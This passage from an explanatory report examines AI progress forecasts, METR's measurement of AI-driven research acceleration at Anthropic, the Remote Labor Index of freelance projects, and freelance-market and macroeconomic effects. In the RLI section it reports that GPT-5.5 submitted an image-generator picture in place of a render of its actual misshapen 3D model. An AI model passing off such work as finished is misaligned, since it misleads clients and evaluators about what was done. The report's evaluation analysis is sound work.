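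Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) came to share some of these doubts. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they write that it is unclear what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, and that perhaps no finite horizon would be enough. They also note that people disagree strongly about whether the trend should bend upwards, which greatly affects the predicted date. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they subtract 1 and estimate how long the remainder takes to double. An uplift of 2 would become 3 after one doubling, 5 after two and 9 after three.

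### Why long work is harder than it looks

A 50 per cent success rate would get most employees dismissed. To see what a 16-hour horizon implies about reliability, suppose that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of work. If its horizon is H hours, its chance of finishing a task of t hours is then

P(success) = 2^(−t/H)

With H at 16, the agent has about a 4.2 per cent chance of failing each hour. It completes 16-hour tasks half the time, 5-hour tasks about 80 per cent of the time, and 14-minute tasks 99 per cent of the time. It would finish a 40-hour week's work without a fatal mistake 18 per cent of the time, and a 2,000-hour year's work practically never. To have an even chance of finishing the year's work, its hourly chance of failure would have to drop from one in 24 to about one in 2,900.

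METR's results for one model provide a check on this. Claude Opus 4.5, as first measured, had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A constant failure rate would have put the 80 per cent horizon at 93 minutes, so the model was much less reliable on short tasks than that assumption predicts.

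The model evidently doesn't fail at a steady rate, probably because it handles some kinds of task well at almost any length and others badly even when they are short. A model that lacked the skill for one task in four could not reach an 80 per cent success rate at any task length, however reliably it did the rest.

This unevenness lowers the success rate on short tasks but raises it on very long ones. A curve of the type METR uses, drawn through the same two points, puts the 99 per cent horizon at about seven seconds, compared with four minutes under a constant failure rate. For tasks 125 times as long as the 50 per cent horizon, the curve gives a success rate of nearly 6 per cent, compared with effectively zero under a constant rate. Both figures are far outside the range METR measured, so they indicate only the direction of the error.

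An AI agent's unreliability matters less when its results are easy to check. A company can have an agent write a program ten times and keep a version that passes its tests. Much of AI research works the same way, because researchers can measure whether a new training method improves scores. But a client who hires an AI to negotiate a lease can't run the negotiation ten times. The scenario's step from automating coding to automating AI research is therefore more plausible than its later step to automating everyone else's work.

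### The authors' marks for their own predictions

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote *AI 2027*, assessed its forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that progress on the quantitative measures was running at about 65 per cent of the pace in the scenario, and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule. In a note added later, they used data up to July to raise the quantitative estimate to about 75 per cent.

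AI 2027 has AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. The authors calculated that at 65 per cent of that pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, which is still fast, given that most people considered the scenario's pace absurd in 2025. They expected slower growth in computing power and staff to push the dates back, before counting any help from automated research. The authors graded their own predictions, and the result depends somewhat on the averaging method. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories gave 75 per cent in February, which would put the transition between roughly August 2027 and late 2028, though the authors thought this average was a worse indicator.

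Their forecasts have moved in both directions.

| When | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion is 2028 |
| January 2026 | The team expects autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives an even chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 |
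| November 2026 | All the authors expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 |

The rows cover different milestones and sometimes different people, so they don't form a single series. HotNews.ro relayed the January figures from the Guardian in an article about Kokotajlo changing his mind. The article quoted Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, as saying that many forecasters had moved their dates later because they had realised how uneven AI's performance is. It also reported that Marcus had dismissed the scenario as science fiction. Ten months later, the same team's dates were earlier than they had been when it published the story.

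### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

The scenario depends on AI speeding up its own improvement. If this feedback loop has started, AI companies should be improving their models faster than before, and AI should be the reason.

Most of the companies' own figures measure activity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In September Anthropic said that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and the figure relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI said the same month that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that does well-defined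 tasks of a few days under human direction. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, has acknowledged that it may fail completely at this goal.

People's reports of their own productivity aren't much better. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median participant estimated that AI tools made them three times as fast but increased the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR also tried to measure the effect directly by having software developers do some tasks with AI and some without. METR (2026) reported in February that the results were unreliable, mainly because more and more developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Those developers are probably the ones AI helps most, so the experiment would underestimate the speed-up. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard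 to measure how long each task took.

Stronger evidence came in November from METR, whose staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October with access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times.

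The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. The score has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

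Other explanations for an acceleration had appeared earlier in the year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of one in three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models rather than to AI doing the research. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, though probably not by enough to speed up progress much. He suspected that Anthropic's Mythos model owed its scores to an unusually large increase in computing power. METR, which could check this against Anthropic's internal records, was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

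The index may also overstate the acceleration, because it covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI may have improved most, and because the baseline period may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable methods, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was one jump, at Mythos, and no change in the rate since. The case for a continuing acceleration therefore depends on models that outsiders can't test.

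Outsiders can't see most of the reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded in a statement that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing what drives the speed-up could help others go faster.

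METR thought the risk report that Anthropic published in August understated the acceleration, even though Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and might have been suspected of exaggerating. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

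Anthropic's staff reported a far larger effect than METR did. In informal polls, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, and pointed out that speeding up individuals is not the same as speeding up the company. But both figures can be right. If AI speeds up 45 per cent of the research process by a factor of 12, and the other 55 per cent is waiting for experiments to run, the whole process goes only 1.7 times as fast. Even if the 45 per cent became infinitely fast, that would rise only to 1.8. On those assumptions, most of the speed-up available from faster work has already happened, and the next gains must come from choosing better experiments or needing fewer of them, which is why research taste matters so much in the authors' forecasts.

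### What the authors made of it

Within a week, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had changed their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculated that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its historical rate, which put the company five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and their estimates of the chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35 to 65 per cent. Six months earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert had predicted 2050 for a roughly similar level of ability.

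If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9, and attributing 80 per cent of that to AI gives 0.72, hence the 1.7. But this result depends heavily on the total speed-up, which METR itself calls very uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a total of 1.3, which would put AI's contribution at only about 1.24. That total would not have surprised Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known AI safety researcher, either, since according to thezvi he had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year. The high end of METR's range would put AI's contribution at 2.6, well beyond what the authors assumed.

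Lifland and colleagues used several methods to get from 1.7 to a date. Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027, and extending its staff's estimates of their own productivity gives mid-2028. Most of the dates are close together, but nearly all the evidence behind them comes from Anthropic, so anything unusual about the company would bias them together.

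Their own forecasting model gives the earliest date, February 2027. The authors ran it with many different settings and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large. The February date therefore comes from runs the authors had considered very unlikely, in which everything goes fast. If METR's figure is somewhat too high, the method picks out the wrong runs. When the authors also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the dates moved later. They say they don't yet know why their model was wrong, and that they published quickly because the subject was urgent.

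AI could speed up research without setting off a runaway loop. Suppose each doubling in the quality of AI software doubles the effective amount of research effort. If each doubling needs one and a half times as much effort as the last, it takes three-quarters as long. If the first took 12 months, the next two would take nine and just under seven, and any number of doublings would fit within four years. If ideas get harder to find and each doubling needs two and a half times as much effort as the last, the intervals lengthen to 15 months and then nearly 19. AI would be doing most of the research in both cases. Researchers call the first case a software-only singularity, because it happens without any more chips. One method used in AI 2027, a simple model by Tom Davidson, predicts superintelligence in about a year if there is a software-only singularity, but whether there would be one is disputed.

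METR's evidence bears on this only indirectly. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data to further progress over the next twelve months. But its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment, and Infobae reports that METR has no confidence in this conclusion. The acceleration is probably real, and AI is probably responsible for much of it. A confident forecast of 2027 depends on the loop continuing to accelerate, and whether it will is still unknown.

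### From AI research to other work and decisions

So far AI complements Anthropic's researchers more than it replaces them. They told METR that AI advances research mainly by assisting them, not through work it does entirely by itself, though METR saw signs that such independent work would soon matter more. Researchers doing several times as much with AI is what Autor's argument would predict as long as some part of the work still needs them, but the AI 2027 scenario requires that part to shrink to nothing.

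Even then, an AI that is superb at AI research would not automatically be able to do other jobs. *AI 2027* relies on it to work out how. It could design training methods that need less data, or systems that learn on the job, which Dwarkesh Patel thinks today's models can't properly do. That is reasonable to expect of a superhuman researcher, but some of what it would need to know is not inside an AI company. An AI can run a million programming experiments in a data centre, but it can't learn that way how a particular hospital schedules its operating theatres or why a client left. Performance on paid freelance projects is better evidence than coding benchmarks of whether AI could move into other jobs. Murray made a similar point about *AI 2027*, arguing that AI would need many more practical skills to handle the complexity of the real world and that enormous inertia would delay complete social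 change.

Whether people hand over decisions to AI depends on their choices as well as on the technology. The November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, though their authors want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him and that President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang did not. When Amodei made his appeal, METR was at Anthropic measuring how much the company had sped up.

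## The Remote Labor Index: AI agents on paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests AI agents on work that freelancers have already done for money, such as animated adverts, floor plans, sound effects and dashboards. Little of the work is software or research. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that studies the risks of AI, built the index with the data company Scale AI. The index's main measure is the automation rate, the share of projects on which human judges find the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent in October 2025 and, according to a news report, 41.3 per cent in November 2026.

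### How the test works

For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork, a large freelance platform, and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They added some projects from elsewhere, discarded unsuitable ones and ended up with 240. Each consists of a brief, the files the freelancer worked from, and the finished work. The freelancers reported that the projects took more than 6,000 hours and were worth $143,991. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few were far larger, which raises the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

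The projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. The researchers left out anything that requires physical labour, a team or conversation with the client, and anything whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. These exclusions make the test easier for AI than freelance work in general. But they also left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects, which makes the test harder. An automation rate of 41 per cent on this test could therefore mean that AI can do more or less than 41 per cent of remote work.

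Three people compare each piece of AI work with the professional's and consider whether a reasonable client would accept it, and the majority decides. In 2025 this took them 11 minutes on average. They agreed 94.4 per cent of the time, but high agreement was likely anyway because nearly all the AI's work was failing. Two judges who each passed 3 per cent of projects at random would also agree 94 per cent of the time. The researchers' audits are more reassuring. They rechecked every success, and two of them reviewed work from 50 randomly chosen projects and found none that the judges had wrongly failed. Mazeika and colleagues expect judges to agree less often as the AI's work becomes more complex.

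### One project from brief to verdict

One of the ten projects that the researchers have made public is the redesign of an apartment. Brand and Burnham report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, that it took a professional 22 hours. The client supplied an official floor plan, photographs of the bathroom and some measurements. The client wanted three bathroom designs with at least three rendered views of each, the 3D files for those designs, six furniture layouts, and a clean computer drawing of the whole plan. The client also wanted plans for the lighting, sockets, floor finishes and toilet installation in the chosen layout.

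In the 2025 tests, the agents' instructions told them not to ask questions, although a freelancer can usually call the client. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes tests from July 2026 in which each agent had up to 24 hours, a computer with over 30 professional programs, and a budget of $50 per project ($150 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which costs more to run). A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would, and the first kept revising it until the second agent approved it or the budget ran out.

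OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the new bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was a misshapen block without surface textures. Fable 5's floor plan and 3D model were the best of the three submissions that the Center for AI Safety compared, but the Center said no client would accept them as finished work. The project therefore counted as a failure, and Fable 5 received no partial credit.

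GPT-5.5's bathroom also shows why the judges are still human. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it gave older models about the right combined score. The AI judge then gave GPT-5.5 17.9 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 18.8 per cent, while human judges gave them 6.25 and 8.33 per cent. It put the models in roughly the right order but greatly overstated what the new ones could do. To catch a fake render, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look at the geometry. AI judges are bad at this for the same reason that AI workers are bad at making 3D models.

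### The scores since October 2025

| Published | Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Fable 5's initial score was slightly higher, at 16.1 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Judges had by then assessed only 218 of the 240 projects, and the final score could have been as low as 14.6 per cent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. These figures imply 35 successes at that point, and the final score implies three more among the remaining 22 projects.

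The score for Fable 5.2 should be treated with some caution because it comes second-hand from Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?*, a Dutch news report that reproduces the top of the leaderboard for 10 November. All five scores in the report do correspond to whole numbers of projects out of 240, as genuine scores should. Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 21.3 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra third with 20.8.

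The rise from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent is a 16.5-fold increase, or just over four doublings, in a little more than a year, so the doubling time is about three months. Welingelichte Kringen attributes the same figure to the Center for AI Safety. The estimate is rough because the first score represents only six projects. Allowing for chance, the true rate in October 2025 could have been from about 1 to 5 per cent, and the doubling time from a little over two months to a little over four. The estimate also depends on one exceptional model. If Opus 5.5 had the top score, the doubling time would be four months.

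Some of the rise in scores since 2025 must come from giving the agents better conditions, but the published scores don't show how much. In 2025, agents typically had an hour, and the average attempt cost $2.34. By July 2026, they had a day, a much larger budget and a critic. Brand and Burnham suspected in February that the first evaluations had understated what models could do, but noted that Opus 4.5 scored only about 4 per cent even after the researchers had improved the setup.

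A percentage can't keep doubling. At the same pace, 41.3 per cent would become 83 per cent in February 2027 and 165 per cent in May. Extending the odds, the ratio of successes to failures, makes more sense because they have no upper limit. The odds were 6 to 234 in October 2025 and 99 to 141 in November 2026, doubling about every 2.6 months. If that continued, the score would be about 61 per cent in February 2027, 78 per cent in May and 95 per cent in November.

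That projection assumes that the remaining projects only need more of the abilities that models already have. Some may depend on an ability that current models almost completely lack, in which case the score would level off until a new model had it. Even a skilled human might not reach 100 per cent, since a second professional given the same briefs would probably do worse than the first on some of them.

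A high automation rate doesn't make AI cheap, either. If Fable 5 had used its full $150 on every project in July, it would have spent about $950 for each success, while the professionals charged $633 on average. The true figure is probably lower, because the Center set the budget high enough that most attempts wouldn't use it all. But a client who gets one good result in six also needs someone who can open the files and judge which one it is. At a rate of 41 per cent, spending the full budget on every project would work out to about $360 per success.

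### What the agents get right and wrong

The 2025 agents succeeded on few projects, mostly in audio, images, writing and data. They made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment, designed Halloween adverts for Facebook, wrote reports and programmed interactive charts. They also tended to succeed on cheaper projects. Manus completed 2.5 per cent of the projects but earned only 1.2 per cent of the money ($1,720 of $143,991).

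Mazeika and colleagues sorted the judges' written reasons from about 400 evaluations. They found poor quality in 45.6 per cent of the AI's deliverables, missing parts in 35.7 per cent, corrupted or unusable files in 17.6 per cent, and inconsistencies between files in 14.8 per cent. Some deliverables had more than one problem. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Others drew houses that changed appearance from one view to the next.

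The researchers trace many of these failures to agents being unable to check their own work. A coding agent can run its code and read the error message, but checking a game or an animation requires playing the game or watching the animation against its soundtrack, which 2025 models did badly. The critic agent introduced in 2026 was meant to do this checking, and the Center for AI Safety says it improved results.

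By July the failures were often less crude. One client wanted a new version of an engagement ring, with a marquise-cut stone instead of the original emerald cut. Fable 5's ring looked good at first, but close up the prongs holding the stone were plain rounded lumps. Judges now have to look harder to find flaws and are more likely to miss some. Brand and Burnham had already complained in February that the researchers say little about how they keep judges from relying on superficial appearance.

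It is less clear what Fable 5.2 does better than its predecessors. Welingelichte Kringen lists audio, images, reports and data retrieval as AI's strengths, but this matches the list in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, which describes the models of 2025. Those categories alone can't explain why Fable 5.2 completed 56 more projects than Fable 5.1.

The July results also bear on Marcus's objection to measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by the hours that professionals had needed, and found that the models did no worse on longer projects and, if anything, did slightly better. An AI can finish in minutes some digital art or programming that would take a person hours, but fail to transcribe music that a skilled musician could write down quickly. The Center concluded that METR's time horizons don't fit such a wide range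 of work.

### Why completing a project is less than doing a job

Brand and Burnham think high scores on the RLI would not show that AI can automate whole professions. Each project's brief and files contain exactly what the agent needs. The agent works alone, hands in one result, and never has to find out what the client wants or revise a design that the client's partner dislikes. It also doesn't need to know a company's policies or what other departments are doing. They expect AI that does well on such tests to change jobs as coding agents have changed programming, with people spending less time on execution and more on planning, delegating and checking.

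Brand and Burnham compared the RLI with two similar tests. OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks that experts devised for 44 occupations, and the tasks take professionals about seven hours on average. APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, has 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, which take about two hours and require the agent to find what it needs among irrelevant and duplicate files. In February 2026 the best scores were 74 per cent on GDPval, 30 per cent on APEX-Agents and 4 per cent on the RLI. Brand and Burnham thought the RLI would probably take the longest to saturate. Nine months later the best RLI score was higher than the best APEX-Agents score had been in February.

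Brand and Burnham's objection is much stronger for employees than for freelancers. An in-house designer attends meetings, remembers last year's campaign and decides what needs doing, and the RLI tests none of this. A freelancer hired to make a logo often does just receive a short brief and hand over a file, and Brand and Burnham accept that clean instructions are more realistic for freelance work. If an AI delivers a logo that the client would have accepted from a person, it has replaced the freelancer for that project, even if it could never do an in-house designer's job. But someone still has to write the brief, and real clients often don't know what they have left out, whereas the RLI's researchers checked that every brief was complete.

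Mazeika and colleagues argue that AI could eventually take over not only the projects in the test but also the new jobs that displaced workers would move into. When electronic calculators replaced people who did calculations for a living, those people retrained for work the machines couldn't do. An AI that could do all current remote work without being trained specifically for it would probably have the general cognitive skills to learn the new jobs too. If so, workers would get less protection from the effect Autor describes, in which automation raises the value of the remaining tasks. This applies only to an AI that scores near the top across all kinds of remote work, and 41 per cent on a selection of projects is far below that.

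### Surges and gradual gains

Workers would have more time to adapt if AI improved slowly at everything than if it suddenly mastered their job. METR's results suggest something close to sudden mastery in software. Based on the curve from Claude Opus 4.5's two time horizons, an AI's horizon must double about eleven times for its success rate on tasks of a given length to rise from 10 to 90 per cent. At recent rates, this takes between two and a half and four years. AI masters short tasks before longer ones, so someone whose work consists of long tasks might see little threat until shortly before it arrived.

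MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) announced a study that found AI is instead improving gradually across many work tasks. If this is the general pattern, AI will take over a growing share of most people's tasks at about the same time, and few occupations will go from safe to obsolete in a couple of years. Workers would get earlier warning, but those who do long and complicated tasks could not count on being the last affected.

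The RLI supports part of this picture, because long projects have been no safer from automation than short ones. It doesn't support the idea that change will be slow. In April 2026, MIT FutureTech's announcement could still cite AI's failure on more than 95 per cent of freelance projects as a reason to doubt predictions of rapid progress. If the November score is right, the failure rate had fallen to 59 per cent by then. Progress can be gradual on average across the economy but very fast in a field such as illustration or video, and workers' livelihoods depend on the pace in their own field.

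### What has happened to freelancers

*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how AI has changed the market for freelance work. It follows 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. Siddiq and Zhang, of UCLA's business school, wanted to know whether clients still care as much about which freelancer they hire.

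They predicted how many contracts each freelancer would get each quarter, using the person's profile, work history, ratings and hourly rate, and calculated how much each kind of information contributed to the prediction. They then compared how these contributions changed after ChatGPT's release in categories of work more and less exposed to AI. In the most exposed categories, relative to a category with no exposure, the importance of everything that signals a freelancer's skill fell by about 7.8 per cent, while the importance of price rose by about 1.1 per cent. Both effects grew over time. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that demand in the exposed categories also fell by about 7 per cent.

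The 7.8 per cent figure measures how well skill signals predict who gets hired, not a fall in pay. Siddiq and Zhang interpret it as commoditization. Experiments have found that AI improves less skilled people's work more than experts' work. If clients know this, they have less reason to pay extra for an expert. As this explanation predicts, demand in exposed categories shifted towards cheaper freelancers, and the advantage of a strong profile shrank. Freelancers in such a market can keep working and still lose much of the reward for being skilled.

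The study probably understates the damage. Siddiq and Zhang collected the profiles in March 2026, so they missed anyone who had already closed their account, and presumably some of those people left for lack of work. They also had to use the hourly rates posted that month for the whole period, though they found that rates change little over time.

Counts of job postings show larger falls. According to 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese article on the freelance market, the data firm Vollna found that postings on Upwork fell in 11 of 12 main categories in 2025, with writing down 32 per cent, IT and networking 27 per cent, and translation 20 per cent. In the first half of 2026, entry-level postings fell 29.3 per cent and all postings 19.1 per cent. Upwork's management said AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less, and more than half of the RLI's projects cost less than $500.

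Upwork lowered its forecast of 2026 revenue from $760–790 million to $730–750 million, assuming faster automation by AI. But PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand* reports that changes to Google's search engine were also sending the site fewer new clients. A fall in total postings on Upwork therefore combines the effects of AI and of Google's changes. Siddiq and Zhang's comparison between categories is less affected by this problem, since a change in Google's search would probably affect writers and accountants alike.

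OpenAI and Upwork gave a more cheerful account in OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, published on 10 November 2026. Both companies have an interest in the result, since OpenAI sells the AI and Upwork sells access to the freelancers. They also already had a partnership to offer AI training certificates. According to Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026), AI-related postings had fixed budgets about 52 per cent larger than other postings in the same line of work and month. But the hourly rates on offer were only 1.5 per cent higher, and hourly contracts involved about 41 per cent more hours, so AI projects are mainly bigger.

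These comparisons cover only jobs that clients still post. They leave out clients who make a poster with ChatGPT and never advertise the job, so the comparisons can't show whether AI has created more freelance work than it has removed.

Upwork (2026) reported that contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90 per cent in a year, while earnings per contract fell by 13 per cent, so total earnings in the field rose by about 65 per cent. Professional services in which an expert uses AI did better, with 72 per cent more work and earnings up by 22 per cent. AI seems to complement these experts while lowering the price of simpler work.

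Some of the new work is repairing what AI has done. In a survey of online freelancers, PYMNTS's *The Wage to Wallet™ Index* found that clients had asked 36.6 per cent of them to fix or finish AI-produced work and 28.7 per cent to lower their rates because AI could do the work more cheaply. Even so, 45 per cent had more work than a year earlier and only 15 per cent had less. Upwork's chief executive, Hayden Brown, told Edgecliffe-Johnson in *Upwork’s CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers* (2026) that clients' AI agents had begun posting jobs on the platform for tasks they couldn't complete, though without much success.

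The RLI suggests that AI could complete almost none of the animation, architecture and 3D design projects for most of the period this market data covers. Siddiq and Zhang's data end in March 2026, and the OpenAI and Upwork figures on pay and hours end in April, when the best automation rate was still about 4 per cent. Vollna reported the steepest fall in postings for writing, which the RLI excluded because AI could already do so much of it. If clients respond the same way to AI that can animate and draw plans, the effect should begin to appear in the data for 2027.

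## Acemoglu's estimate: a small economic effect over ten years

Illustration and video are small parts of the economy, so AI could take over much of the work in both without greatly changing national income. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated in 2024, Acemoglu (2025) expected AI to raise productivity across the American economy by no more than 0.66 per cent in total over ten years. His central calculation can be redone on a pocket calculator.

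### From tasks to productivity

Acemoglu estimated total factor productivity, or how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. He used a version of Hulten's theorem, under which productivity rises when one part of the economy becomes cheaper to run. The rise equals that part's share of GDP times the proportion of its costs saved. If deliveries make up 2 per cent of GDP and become 10 per cent cheaper, productivity rises by 0.2 per cent.

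Acemoglu estimated that AI could affect 19.9 per cent of the economy, using ratings by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues of how far language models could help with or take over each task that American workers do. Automating a task can cost more than it saves, so he also needed the share of the affected tasks that firms could profitably automate within ten years. He took 23 per cent from a study of computer vision by Maja Svanberg and colleagues at MIT. Multiplying the two gives 4.6 per cent of tasks.

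The saving on each task came from two early experiments. In one, AI cut the time professionals needed for writing by about 40 per cent, and in the other it raised the output of customer-service agents by 14 per cent. Acemoglu used the average, 27 per cent. Labour makes up only about 53.5 per cent of the cost of the affected tasks, so the total cost falls by 14.4 per cent. The whole calculation is

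productivity gain = 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066

or 0.66 per cent. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical essay, gives this as about 0.06 per cent a year and contrasts it with the much larger forecasts of many other economists. GDP would grow somewhat more than productivity, by roughly 1 to 1.5 per cent over the decade, because firms would also invest in new equipment.

Acemoglu thought even 0.66 per cent was probably too high. The experiments used tasks that are easy to learn because success is easy to recognise. Many other tasks, such as finding the cause of a persistent cough, depend on context and have no clear measure of success. He assumed smaller savings on those tasks, which reduced his estimate to 0.53 per cent.

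The 5 per cent in Acemoglu's paper is a share of tasks, which is easy to mistake for a share of jobs. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* reports him as saying that AI would be ready to take over, or heavily aid, only around 5 per cent of jobs in the next decade. The tasks could be a few minutes of everybody's day, so the estimate could hold without anyone losing a job.

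### Which number carries the result

The formula multiplies its inputs, so doubling any one of them doubles the answer, and the inputs that matter most are those that could be most wrong. Estimates of the share of tasks AI can do differ somewhat. *AI and the Labor Market*, from the American Action Forum, a Washington policy institute, cites 14 per cent from an MIT study and 25 per cent from Goldman Sachs. Using either figure in Acemoglu's formula hardly changes his conclusion.

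| Change to the inputs | Tasks affected | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6% | 0.66% |
| AI can do 14% of tasks | 3.2% | 0.47% |
| AI can do 25% of tasks | 5.8% | 0.83% |
| Labour saving doubles to 54% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| Every exposed task is worth automating | 19.9% | 2.9% |
| Firms use AI for half of all tasks | 50% | 7.2% |

The labour saving can't exceed 100 per cent, which is less than four times Acemoglu's figure. The share of tasks affected could rise almost 22-fold before it reached 100 per cent. So his result is small mainly because he expects firms to use AI for very few tasks. (The bottom row is only a rough guide, since Hulten's theorem works best for small changes. If half of all tasks became much cheaper, prices and spending would shift enough to change the answer.)

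The 23 per cent now looks like the weakest input. A firm that wanted a computer-vision system usually had to pay someone to build and train it for a particular task, which was worthwhile only if enough people did that task. A language model is already trained, and one subscription covers many tasks. The 19.9 per cent is also out of date, because the ratings are from 2023, well before AI agents could complete any sizeable share of the projects on the Remote Labor Index.

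A survey from August 2024 provides another check on Acemoglu's estimate. Generative AI was then assisting with between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of American working hours. The researchers estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 per cent, assuming that AI saves 25 per cent of the time in those hours, close to Acemoglu's 27 per cent. His inputs imply a labour saving of only 1.2 per cent over the whole decade (4.6 per cent of tasks times 27 per cent). On these figures, Americans had already achieved about 10 to 70 per cent of that saving within two years of ChatGPT's release. If AI assists with 18 per cent of hours by 2030, as the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect, the same calculation gives 4.5 per cent.

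Goldman Sachs economists think generative AI could raise labour productivity by 15 per cent once firms have fully integrated it, according to eWeek's *Goldman Sachs*. That is about twelve times the gain Acemoglu's inputs imply. If AI affects 25 per cent of tasks, it would have to save 60 per cent of the labour on them to produce such a gain. On those figures, Goldman's share of tasks is roughly five times Acemoglu's, and its saving per task is roughly twice his. Some of the difference comes from timing, because Goldman's figure assumes complete adoption, while Acemoglu counts only what firms will find profitable within ten years.

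Acemoglu's figure also covers only automation and help with existing tasks, leaving out any productivity gains from new products or faster scientific research. It therefore isn't evidence against the *AI 2027* scenario, in which nearly all the growth comes from AI that does research.

### Why AI might spread slowly

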